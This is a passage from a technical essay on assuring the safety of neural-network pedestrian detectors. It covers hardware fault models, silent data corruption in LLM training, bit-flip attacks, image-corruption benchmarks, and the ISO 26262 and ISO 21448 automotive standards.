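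The fault-injection prediction failed for crashes. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues attribute the failure to hardware that the injectors could not reach: the scheduler, the dispatcher, the queues and the other circuitry that manages thousands of parallel threads. Crashes also come from corrupted communication with the host computer, and from error-correcting code (ECC) when it detects an error it can't correct. Switching ECC on cut the average silent error rate of the K40c by a factor of up to 21, but raised the crash rate by up to five times.

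A computer crash is usually a better failure for a car than a silent error, but a fault-injection campaign that misses most crashes still distorts the safety argument. An engineer who took Powell's λ (the failure rate) and p (the chance that a failed computer stops) from such a campaign would underestimate λ and, if anything, underestimate p too. The car would then stop in the road far more often than its safety case predicted.

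Faults in the hidden circuitry can also silently corrupt many values at once. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) draws on detailed circuit simulations in which one fault in a shared unit, such as the scheduler, could corrupt the output of every thread in a warp, a group of threads (32 on these GPUs) that execute the same instruction together. A fault-injection campaign that flips one bit in one value never produces 32 related wrong values at once, and a network that tolerates the single flipped bit may not tolerate the larger error.

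### Chips that make the same mistake again

A chip still works after a neutron has disturbed it, whereas a manufacturing defect or a worn circuit remains. Operators of very large data centres were among the first to see how much this matters. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook in which processors returned wrong results that their own error reporting did not catch. Such errors appear as unexplained faults in application software, and engineers can take months to find the cause. Facebook looked for more by running a large library of tests on hundreds of thousands of machines. Hochschild and colleagues described the same kind of problem that year in *Cores That Don't Count*. Both teams traced it to defects in particular devices, which show errors only at certain temperatures or levels of use.

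Training large language models has since made the problem more visible, because one run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six unplanned interruptions attributed to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate that such an event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

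Ma and colleagues then studied real defective hardware rather than injected faults. A cloud provider lent them 15 nodes (servers with several accelerators each) that had failed the provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy node and trained identical models on both. Their software made every healthy node produce exactly the same numbers, so any difference within a pair came from the defect.

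The errors varied widely across the 15 nodes. In one experiment, which compared the outputs of individual parts of the model, the worst node computed about 2.9 per cent of the values incorrectly in one type of calculation. Another computed roughly one value in 100 trillion incorrectly, and three nodes produced no errors. On some nodes, the errors came in bursts separated by long periods of correct operation. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100.

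The effect on the trained models was harder to see. When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the loss (the measure of error that developers watch) looked the same on defective and healthy nodes, even as the weights drifted apart. One node showed no difference for 450 steps, and then its weights began to diverge quickly. When they fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, most defective nodes produced models about as good as the healthy node's. But on one node, the loss jumped near the end of training on a reading-comprehension task, and the model scored 0 per cent, compared with 90.79 per cent for the model trained on the healthy node. The loss did not jump when the same node was used for another task.

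Checking more thoroughly for errors also made them rarer. When Ma and colleagues compared only the gradients, which determine each update of the weights, one node produced corrupted results at every training step. The same node rarely produced errors when they checked every part of the calculation, which required extra communication and left the chips less busy. A developer could run a thorough diagnostic test on such a chip, find nothing and return it to service.

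Fifteen nodes that had already failed a provider's tests are a small and selected sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common the defects missed by those tests are. They are enough to show how a defective chip differs from the random-flip model, in which flips are independent and equally likely on every chip. In a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 cars, the detectors together produce 10,000 wrong frames a day. If random particles cause the errors, each car gets about one wrong frame a day, which hardly affects a planner that follows pedestrians from frame to frame. If one defective chip causes them, the fleet's average failure rate is the same, but a single car gets a wrong frame about every nine seconds, or all 10,000 during the hottest hour of the afternoon.

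Running a calculation twice and comparing the answers catches a random bit flip caused by a particle, because a second particle is very unlikely to cause the same error, but it may miss a defective circuit, which can make the same mistake twice when given the same numbers under the same conditions. Ma and colleagues therefore suggest repeating part of the work on separate hardware. They also tried a checksum method for matrix multiplication, but it did not reliably detect the corruption.

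Researchers looked for protection with less overhead in two 2026 studies. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) found that intermittent faults in models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters caused brief jumps in the loss, lasting differences in the weights and undefined values that spread through the calculation. Their method limited the damage by flagging suspicious updates and repeating the latest training step. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that faults in the forward pass did lasting harm mainly in the part of the network that computes queries and keys, which determine how strongly each word draws on the others. By concentrating protection on the vulnerable calculations, they kept training close to normal while adding 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the running time. However, Xia and colleagues injected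 their faults, and Ma and colleagues warn that simulated corruption may differ from corruption in real hardware.

Most hardware fault lists leave out faults that occur during training. For a pedestrian detector, a defective chip in a data centre can corrupt the weights a year before anyone installs them in a car. The chip in the car may then pass every fault-injection test while correctly running a damaged network. Any accuracy test would reveal a complete failure, such as a model with 0 per cent accuracy, but it might miss a small loss of accuracy on a rare type of pedestrian.

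### Flips that somebody chooses

The discussion so far assumes that faults are accidental. Rakin and colleagues studied how few bits an attacker would need to flip to make a network fail if the attacker could choose which ones. Their main example was ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 8-bit weights occupy about 93 million bits. It initially classified 69.8 per cent of test images correctly. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, but flipping 13 chosen bits lowered it to 0.1 per cent, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. Two larger networks of the same family needed only 11 flips, and AlexNet needed 17. These are medians over five trials.

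The contrast holds for 8-bit weights. For floating-point weights, Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly picked weight was enough to make ResNet-18 useless. Li and colleagues measured low corruption rates for floating-point numbers, but they put their faults in latches, where each fault affected a single calculation in a single run. A corrupted weight stays in memory, and the network uses it for every image until someone reloads it.

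The attacker in these experiments knew all the weights and had a small sample of images, but not the training data. Rakin and colleagues tried training the network to withstand flipped bits, but this didn't help, because the attacker could choose from 93 million bits and there were always some that did harm when flipped.

An injection campaign with random flips would almost certainly never find those 13 bits. There are about 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 13 bits from 93 million, and although many other choices presumably do comparable damage, the 100 random flips suggest that they make up a small share. The expected harm from random faults is the sum of P(f) × h(f), where P(f) is the probability of fault f and h(f) is the harm it does, so a very harmful fault with a tiny probability adds almost nothing. An attacker, however, picks the most harmful fault within reach, however unlikely a particle would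 be to cause it, so failure rates measured with a beam or an injector don't bound the harm from an attack. The safety case therefore needs an argument about who can reach the memory and what they can change. In Freiling and Armknecht's account, this kind of assumption can become false overnight.

Rowhammer is an effect in which heavy access to some rows of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. Researchers had known about it for years in the memory of ordinary processors. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA A6000, a popular workstation GPU that cloud providers also rent out, and used the flips to reduce the accuracy of machine-learning models. Early GPU attacks produced few flips, which limited their use, and NVIDIA recommended error-correcting codes (ECC) as the main defence. *GPUThor* (2026) reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks and concludes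 that ECC is not a secure defence.

Error-correcting codes (ECC) had worked well against neutrons because they correct one wrong bit per word, and particles rarely flip two bits in the same word. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues put the share of such multiple flips at about 2 per cent for the GPU's registers. An attacker could cause them more often. The entry "bit flips: corrected by ECC" may therefore be well supported in a safety case about particles but wrong in one that has to cover sabotage, even for the same chip.

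### Where the simple model is good enough

Random single-bit injection is still useful. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran 50,000 flips per GPU generation in about 350 hours on ordinary GPUs, whereas a beam test requires time at one of a few national laboratories. Engineers can also repeat an injection bit for bit and follow the error through each layer, which a beam test does not allow. Beam tests also cover only faults caused by neutrons, not those caused by worn circuits or attackers.

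Whether the simple model is good enough depends on what the developer wants to learn. Arlat and colleagues separate two uses of fault injection. The first is to find mistakes in the mechanisms that should handle faults. For this use, the injected faults need not be as frequent or as rare as they are in the field. If an injected bit flip gets past a range check that should have caught it, the check has a flaw, however rare the flip is. The second use is to forecast how the system will perform in service, and any difference between the injected faults and the real ones can make the forecast less accurate.

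A fault model that leaves out some faults can still rank two designs correctly if the difference between them is large and the missing faults affect both about equally. This may be the case when the designs share the same scheduler, memory and host computer. For AlexNet, Li and colleagues calculated a failure rate of 0.42 FIT for the arithmetic circuits with the wide-range number format and 0.002 FIT with the narrower one. The rates differ by a factor of 210, so the ranking would hold despite a fivefold error in either direction. A ranking is less reliable when one design moves work into circuitry that the injector can't reach, because faults there aren't counted and the design looks better as a result.

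Fault-injection results are also only partly repeatable. On the same GPU, SASSIFI and NVBitFI gave harm probabilities that differed by 18 per cent on average and by a factor of 2.6 for one program. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the compiler, which translates a program into the chip's instructions, because the two tools relied on different versions of it. If a developer updates the compiler after the injection campaign, the detector in the car will differ slightly from the one tested.

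The model is weakest when used to show that a chip stays under a fixed limit, which is what developers most often want it for in a safety case. Suppose a developer calculates 3 FIT of silent errors against a limit of 10, a margin of about a factor of three. The prediction for YOLOv2 was too low by a factor of 12, even with unit failure rates measured in a beam. An error that large would put the chip's true rate over the limit.

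## Image-corruption tests and the corruptions they omit

Even on a perfect chip, a pedestrian detector can fail if dirt, fog or a faulty image sensor spoils the picture it receives. Engineers usually test for this by adding the problem to photographs whose contents they know, and researchers call such an alteration a corruption. In the notation of the restricted claim, each corruption is an f on the list F, and m(f) is the network's score on the altered photographs. These lists mix faults with weather, since snow counts as a corruption even though it breaks nothing.

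### Fifteen corruptions and one score

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which researchers have since used widely to compare image classifiers. It applies 15 types of corruption to images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled categories. Three are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four come under weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five levels of severity, making 75 altered versions of the test set.

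The score compares a network with the older AlexNet. Let E(s,c) be the share of images that the network gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, and let A(s,c) be the same share for AlexNet. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)].

Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption, since fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE(c) values. AlexNet's mCE is 100 per cent by definition, and lower is better.

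ResNet-50, a later classifier, improves on AlexNet with an mCE of 76.7 per cent, but it also makes fewer mistakes on clean photographs (23.9 per cent, against AlexNet's 43.5). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore computed a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 per cent on it, so corruption raised its error rate by slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Some newer designs did better on both measures. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2 per cent and a relative score of 80.1.

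The mean corruption error (mCE) does not show how widely results vary between corruptions. ResNet-50's corruption error is 57 per cent for brightness and 89 per cent for frosted glass. The mCE also gives every corruption the same weight, although Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over corruptions at roughly their real-world frequency. Frosted glass therefore counts as much as fog, which a car is likely to meet more often.

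"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" discourages training on its 15 test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure performance on corruptions the model hasn't seen. It allows training on other distortions and supplies four extra corruptions for tuning. Because the list of test corruptions is long and diverse, the paper says better scores should "indicate general robustness gains". Later experiments tested that expectation.

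### A list derived from the parts of a camera

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose corruptions that often occur in photographs. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, instead applied failure modes and effects analysis to the camera. In this method, engineers ask how each part of a product can fail and trace the effect on the whole. They examined the lens, the camera body, the colour filter, the image sensor and the processor that turns raw sensor data into a picture, and then checked the result against the literature.

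This produced 26 named failures. Blur, noise, brightness and ice resemble corruptions in ImageNet-C, but dead pixels, banding, lens flare and uncorrected chromatic aberration (coloured fringes around objects) have no counterpart there. ImageNet-C also includes fog and falling snow, which are not among the 26 because they are not camera failures.

Ceccarelli and Secci tested 15 of the 26 failures. They merged two with others that look the same, and dropped three that leave no image, two that they considered very rare, and one that affects only wide-angle lenses. They also dropped salt water, heat and sand, because each can alter an image in many different ways. Dropping these three is a reasonable way to keep the experiment manageable, but it removes the failures whose effects are hardest to predict. The list also omits how often each failure occurs. The method normally ranks failures by probability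 and severity, but they found no reference data to support credible ratings.

They created 130 variants of the 15 failures, such as 25 strengths of blur and 36 patterns of dirt, and applied them to street photographs from Karlsruhe. They then ran six car detectors on the pictures and measured average precision, which combines how many cars a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. On clean images, the detectors scored between 86 and 90 per cent for two-dimensional boxes. Banding and dead pixels lowered scores by at most about four points. Flare lowered the scores of the four single-camera detectors by 27 to 32 points. The stronger of two levels of chromatic aberration, without added blur, left scores between 7 and 68 per cent. ImageNet-C does not include chromatic aberration, so testing with it would not have revealed this drop.

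Some of the 0 per cent scores are suspect. The pictures that the software produced to imitate a failure in colour reconstruction had twice the original height and width. Four detectors scored 0 per cent on them and one crashed. Boxes drawn on an enlarged picture may not line up with the reference boxes even if the detector has found every car, so the test may have measured the effect of the change in size instead of the colour failure.

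Ceccarelli and Secci also injected 17 variants of camera failure, one at a time, into the front camera of a simulated car. The driving agent, a trained network, chose its path from the camera image and the car's speed. The car attempted 150 trips with each variant and 150 with clean images, 2,700 in all, through a town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. A trip failed if the car hit something or ran out of time.

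The car collided on 4 trips with clean images, 5 with a single dead pixel and 6 with banding, differences too small to mean much. The worst results came from black images, heavy blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens. The agent had been trained on blurred and noisy images, so training on blur evidently does not guarantee good driving at every strength of blur. Most collisions happened on turns. The agent could often still avoid a vehicle directly ahead when the image was too poor for it to steer round a corner.

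Some trips succeeded even with completely black images, because the road was straight and nothing was in the way. A test that counts only completed trips would record those as successes. Ceccarelli and Secci left flare out of the driving runs because its position depends on the sun and the simulator already draws some flare. The real crashes covered in the section on Tesla's detector also involved glare.

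### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Developers who find a weakness usually add examples of it to the training data. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) examined how this affects accuracy on distortions the developer did not add. They grouped ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time. They trained one ResNet-50 on ordinary colour pictures and eight more, each on a single kind of altered picture, then tested every network on every kind.

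The specialised networks beat human observers, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, by a large margin on the distortion they had been trained on. On other distortions, this training sometimes helped a little and sometimes made the network worse than the ordinary one. The clearest failure involved salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either was close to guessing on the other.

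Training on more kinds of image did not solve this. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight kinds of image each, omitting uniform noise from one network's training and salt-and-pepper noise from the other's. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight. On the noise omitted from its training, each network scored between 11 and 14 per cent, whereas a network trained on that noise scored above 70. An assurance case that listed those eight kinds of image would have had a passing test for each, but the omitted noise would still have reduced the network's accuracy most of the way to chance.

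The test pictures with uniform noise were also grey, with contrast reduced to 30 per cent, whereas training applied only one manipulation at a time. Part of that failure may therefore come from a combination that was absent from training. The errors could also be systematic, as when ResNet-152, an ordinary pre-trained classifier, labelled almost every picture a bottle under strong uniform noise.

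### Why some training carries over

Geirhos and colleagues found little transfer, but later training methods greatly improved ImageNet-C scores without using any of its 15 corruptions. These methods rely on data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images to the training set. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suspected that some of the augmentations resembled the test corruptions.

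In a first experiment, networks were trained on small pictures in ten categories and tested on motion blur, which was left out of the alterations used in training. Altering the colours of training pictures did not help, but geometric changes such as shifts helped considerably. The training software overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and overlaid copies of a shifted picture look blurred, so the networks trained with shifts had still seen something like motion blur.

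To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used the numbers in the last hidden layer of a trained network, written φ(x) for an image x. For an alteration t, they computed the average change

f(t) = average over images of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)].

Two alterations are similar if they shift these numbers in similar ways. The distance from a training scheme to a test corruption is

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − f̄‖,

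where a runs over sampled training alterations and f̄ is the average of f for the corruption. The formula uses the closest sample because a few similar examples are often enough. When they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

They then trained networks with 512 schemes, one for every subset of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, schemes closer to the corruption tended to give lower error (rank correlation above 0.6). The measure predicted error poorly for brightness, and for one well-known augmentation method it did not predict performance in fog. Drivers often meet both conditions, which limits how far a car developer could rely on the measure.

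If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including plasma patterns, checkerboards and sparkles. They adjusted the severities so that a ResNet-50 with standard training had about the same error rate on the new set as on ImageNet-C, and they chose the ten before seeing how any other method performed on them. The table gives error rates in per cent and the gains over standard training calculated from them.

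| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new set | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix, which blends several simple alterations, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, are practically tied on ImageNet-C. On the new set, AugMix keeps about 60 per cent of its gain and Patch Gaussian about 13 per cent. An engineer choosing between them on the original benchmark would have had no reason to prefer either. (The last row comes from a published model with different training settings, so its gains are less exact.)

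Even the new average depends on a few corruptions. DeepAugment combined with AugMix cut the error by 31 points on one kind of noise but by only about 2 on "inverse sparkles". If the new set had left out the checkerboard and one type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored almost the same as standard training. Mintun and colleagues chose corruptions for their dissimilarity, so their results may be worse than a random sample of real corruptions would give. They recommend holding back a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test, as machine-learning researchers do with data.

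### Perturbations chosen by an attacker

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that, unlike random noise, is calculated to make a network give a wrong answer. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it the right answers for the attacked images. They often use L∞ attacks, which can change every pixel, but by no more than a limit ε.

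Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, examined how well this protects against attacks of other kinds. They trained 48 models against eight types of attack on a 100-category part of ImageNet. Their benchmark uses six attacks that a defender is assumed not to have foreseen: an attack that limits the total change to the image, elastic warping, changes to JPEG compression, fog, snow and a striped pattern called Gabor noise. For each attack, the score is

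100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack).

A score of 100 therefore means that the model does as well as models prepared for that very attack.

| L∞ training limit ε | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Score against L∞ | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
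| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training up to ε = 4 helped against every attack. Increasing ε from 4 to 16 raised the score against the expected attack by 17 points but lowered the mean score against the others by almost 5. A team that measured only L∞ attacks would have taken the stronger training for an improvement. The heavily trained models were still better protected than the undefended one.

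Training against L2, another standard attack, which limits the overall size of the change, raised the mean unforeseen score to 50.7. Training against both L2 and L∞ raised it to 50.9 but took twice as much computation. L2 training substantially improved results against every unforeseen attack except fog.

ImageNet-C also includes fog and snow, but its software generates them at random. Kang and colleagues found that random versions of their attacks had little effect on classifiers, while light snow with adversarially chosen flakes did more damage than heavy random snow. As with chosen bit flips, an average over random cases does not bound what an attacker can do with the same type of corruption.

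### Where robustness carried over

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) makes the best case for optimism. Training a classifier with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered its mCE by more than 23 points. The classifier was then tested on ImageNet-R, a collection of renditions, such as paintings and toys, in 200 ImageNet categories, none of them made by corruption software. Its error rate was 53.2 per cent, against 62.8 for a model pre-trained instead on ten times as much data. On ordinary photographs of the same categories, the augmented model did slightly worse (8.0 per cent error against 7.0), so better recognition of ordinary pictures can't explain its advantage on ImageNet-R.

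The order reversed on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers. The augmented model got 3.9 per cent right and the one with more pre-training got 11.4 per cent. Robustness to synthetic corruptions carried over to one kind of natural change but did little for another. Mintun and colleagues note that Taori and colleagues reached a conflicting conclusion about transfer to real-world corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the synthetic corruptions resembled the real ones in one study but not in the other, an explanation they did not test but which fits their own results.

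Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation, and found no consistent drop in performance on the new corruptions. One of them, a transformer-based image classifier, had an error rate of 44.5 per cent on ImageNet-C and 41.1 per cent on the new set. Another, trained on roughly a billion images, had error rates of 38.1 and 39.2 per cent. Large and varied training data may therefore protect against more corruptions than a list of augmentations does. The protection was weaker against attackers. Kang and colleagues found that training on about a billion images raised a classifier's mean score against unforeseen attacks from 13.4 to only 19.0.

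These networks date from about 2012 to 2020, and their error rates do not describe the vision models of 2026 or vision-language models, which take pictures and text together. Researchers still use the data. For example, *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) analyses the human trials from Geirhos and colleagues' experiment alongside networks trained on single distortions. But an engineer who wants to use a current model has to run the transfer tests on that model, which may be harder than it was in 2018. If the model has trained on billions of pictures from the web, many of them probably blurred, grainy or foggy, the engineer may not know which test corruptions are new to it.

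### What a good average supports

Suppose a developer tests a pedestrian detector on 15 corruptions. The detector finds 95 per cent of pedestrians under each of 14 corruptions, but only 20 per cent in fog. The average is (14 × 95 + 20)/15 = 90 per cent, which meets the 90 per cent requirement used earlier. The restricted claim is still false, because the result in fog is below the threshold. A safety case therefore needs the result for each corruption, preferably at each severity.

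The assurance case also needs the frequency of each corruption. If fog accounts for a fifth of the corrupted images that the car meets, and the other listed corruptions account for the rest, the detector finds 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20 = 80 per cent of pedestrians in those images. If a tenth of all corrupted images instead contain something that is not on the list, and the 80 per cent figure holds for the remainder, the detector might find all or none of the pedestrians in that tenth. The overall figure could then lie anywhere between 72 and 82 per cent, and better results on the listed corruptions cannot narrow that ten-point range.

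The engineer can properly claim only that this version of the network achieved these results on these test images, with corruptions that this software produced at these severities. The same data can support a comparison between two networks, but Patch Gaussian and AugMix show that networks that tie on one list of corruptions may not tie on another. To extend the claim to an unlisted corruption, the engineer has to argue that it resembles something the network handles well, or test corruptions that the training team has never seen. Those corruptions serve this purpose only until the team adjusts the network in response to the results.

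## Automotive standards: from broken parts to insufficient functions

The car industry handles weather and broken parts under different safety standards, although lists of image corruptions group snow with sensor noise. ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers faults such as a dead pixel. ISO wrote a second standard, ISO 21448, for weaknesses such as poor detection in snow.

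### Why one standard was not enough

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from the malfunctioning behaviour of a car's electrical and electronic systems. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) quotes the standard's definition of malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour of an item "with respect to its design intent". Engineers give each hazard a risk level, called an automotive safety integrity level. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), they have to consider how probable, severe and controllable the hazard is. The level determines what they must do about the hazard.

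The approach suits brakes, because a well-designed brake in working order stops the car. If the car doesn't stop, a part has broken or somebody has made a mistake. But a pedestrian detector can miss people while every part works. A network that finds 93 per cent of pedestrians misses seven in every 100, and it still meets its specification if the specification required 90 per cent. ISO 26262 doesn't cover this kind of miss. A draft of the next edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that safety analyses built around ISO 26262 typically don't consider such hazards.

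The definition in ISO 26262 could be read as already covering a detector's failure to see a person in low sun. Nobody designs a detector to miss people, so every miss could count as unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". This reading is hard to sustain because the standard excludes nominal performance. The same ambiguity arises with mistakes in training data.

### Insufficiencies and what triggers them

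ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that come from functional insufficiencies. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes two types, incomplete requirements and technical limitations of the system. For example, a specification might not mention wheelchairs, or a network might fail to detect pedestrians against a bright background. The standard calls the second type a performance insufficiency.

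An insufficiency does no harm until the car meets a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. For example, a network that fails to detect people against a bright background is harmless under an overcast sky, but it misses a pedestrian when the car turns west into the low sun on a clear winter afternoon. A flipped bit similarly has no effect until a computation reads it, but with an insufficiency, engineers have no damaged part to find.

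ISO 21448 divides the scenarios a car may meet into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: overcast street, where tests show that the detector copes | Area 2: low sun, where tests have shown misses |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an untested type of street lamp that happens to cause no trouble | Area 3: a man carrying a mattress, whom the detector would miss and nobody has tested |

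Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. Verification deals mainly with area 2. Engineers run the detector in the known scenarios, compare the results with the requirements, and change the design where the detector falls short. Validation deals with area 3, for example through long drives on varied roads or simulations with randomly chosen conditions, in the hope of encountering scenarios nobody anticipated. The next steps in the ISO standard are to evaluate the residual risk, make a recommendation on release, and set up a process for handling problems that appear once the cars are in use.

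Suppose the low-sun problem starts in area 3. A test driver records a miss at sunset, which moves the scenario to area 2 but doesn't make the cars any safer. The team then trains the network on more sunset images and tests it again. If it now finds enough pedestrians, low sun moves to area 1. But retraining has changed the network, so the old test results don't automatically apply. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on one distortion sometimes made a network worse on others, so the retraining may have moved some other scenarios out of area 1.

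The team could instead exclude low sun from the operational design domain. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that an autonomous vehicle's own system must then, by default, keep the vehicle inside that domain. The car therefore has to recognise low sun. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that if a learned component does this, it will make its own mistakes.

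The four areas require developers to look for what they have missed, which a fault list alone does not. How developers could estimate the size of area 3 is a harder question that should be considered alongside the arguments for stopping the search.

### Sorting the causes of a missed pedestrian

The two standards divide the detector's possible problems roughly as follows.

| Cause | Standard | Reason |
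|---|---|---|
| Bit flip in the weight memory | ISO 26262 | Random hardware fault |
| Camera out of alignment | ISO 26262 | Calibration fault |
| Programming mistake that crops each frame | ISO 26262 | Systematic fault, present in every car |
| Low sun on a clean lens | ISO 21448 | Performance insufficiency and triggering condition |
| No mention of wheelchairs in the requirements | ISO 21448 | Insufficiency of specification |
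| Attacker who flips chosen bits | Neither | Cybersecurity, which has its own standard |

In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction. They classify problems of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) by origin. Hardware, calibration and software problems count as faults in the strict sense of ISO 26262, while environmental interference falls under ISO 21448. A fifth category, "synergistic" faults, covers combinations of these problems and often involves both standards. Their software can inject 94 kinds of problem into recorded sensor data, 41 of them for cameras, at four levels of severity.

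Sorting causes by standard can remove a large part of an analysis. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study that used a systematic hazard analysis to find triggering conditions, began with 103 causal scenarios and kept 55 as relevant to ISO 21448. The other 48 were mainly faults in control units and communication networks, which it left to ISO 26262. Leaving them out is sensible if another team analyses them.

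Dirt on the lens is harder to classify. Possenti and colleagues would call it environmental, but if the car has a washer that should have removed the dirt and the washer is broken, ISO 26262 applies to it. Heat is similarly hard to classify, because it comes from outside the car but can shift a sensor's calibration. A dead traffic signal is broken, but it isn't part of the car, so for the car it is an external condition that the software may or may not handle. An assurance case that lists "bit flips, dirty lens, dead traffic signal" therefore uses the single word "fault" for problems that fall under both standards.

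### One tree for faults and insufficiencies

Engineers often use a fault tree to work out which causes can produce a hazard. The hazard is at the top, with its possible causes below. An OR gate means that any one of the causes beneath it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must be present. A minimal cut set is a combination of causes that produces the hazard only if every cause in it is present, so preventing any one of them stops that combination from producing the hazard.

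A single fault tree for a large system is unmanageable, so engineers may instead draw a component fault tree, which gives each part of the system its own small tree. The outputs of the camera's tree, such as "image too dark", are inputs to the detector's tree. Zeller's 2023 Siemens presentation, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, extends this method to component fault and deficiency trees. A deficiency is a functional insufficiency together with its triggering condition, and it can appear under the same gate as a broken part.

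For a small example, suppose the detector recognises a pedestrian only if it can see at least 40 per cent of the person's outline. A strip of trim has come loose and covers part of the lens, hiding 35 per cent of the outline. In low sun, glare washes out a different 35 per cent. With either problem alone, 65 per cent of the outline remains and the detector draws its box. With both, 30 per cent remains and it misses the pedestrian. Add a bit flip that can cause a miss by itself, and the tree is

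miss = F OR (N AND B AND S),

where F is the harmful bit flip, N is the network's need for 40 per cent of the outline, B is the blocked lens and S is low sun. The minimal cut sets are {F} and {N, B, S}.

Now suppose that the harmful bit flip is present in one encounter in a million, the blocked lens in one in 1,000, and low sun in one in 50. N is a permanent property of the network, so its probability is 1. If the blocked lens and low sun are independent, the chance of a miss from these causes is about

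10⁻⁶ + (10⁻³ × 0.02) = 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The combination accounts for about 95 per cent of this total, so perfect protection against bit flips would barely reduce it. Assuming independence is reasonable for loose trim but poor for road salt, because winter brings both salt and low sun. If salt covers the lens in one in 100 low-sun encounters instead of one in 1,000, the total rises to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, almost ten times as high.

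Two separate analyses could easily miss the combination of a blocked lens and low sun. Engineers working to ISO 26262 test the blocked lens in ordinary light, and the detector passes. Engineers working to ISO 21448 test low sun with a clean lens, and it passes again. Both teams have done what they set out to do and may now consider the issue closed. A shared fault tree can represent the combination with an AND gate, but someone still has to suspect that the two causes interact, and there is little reason to suspect this after both tests pass.

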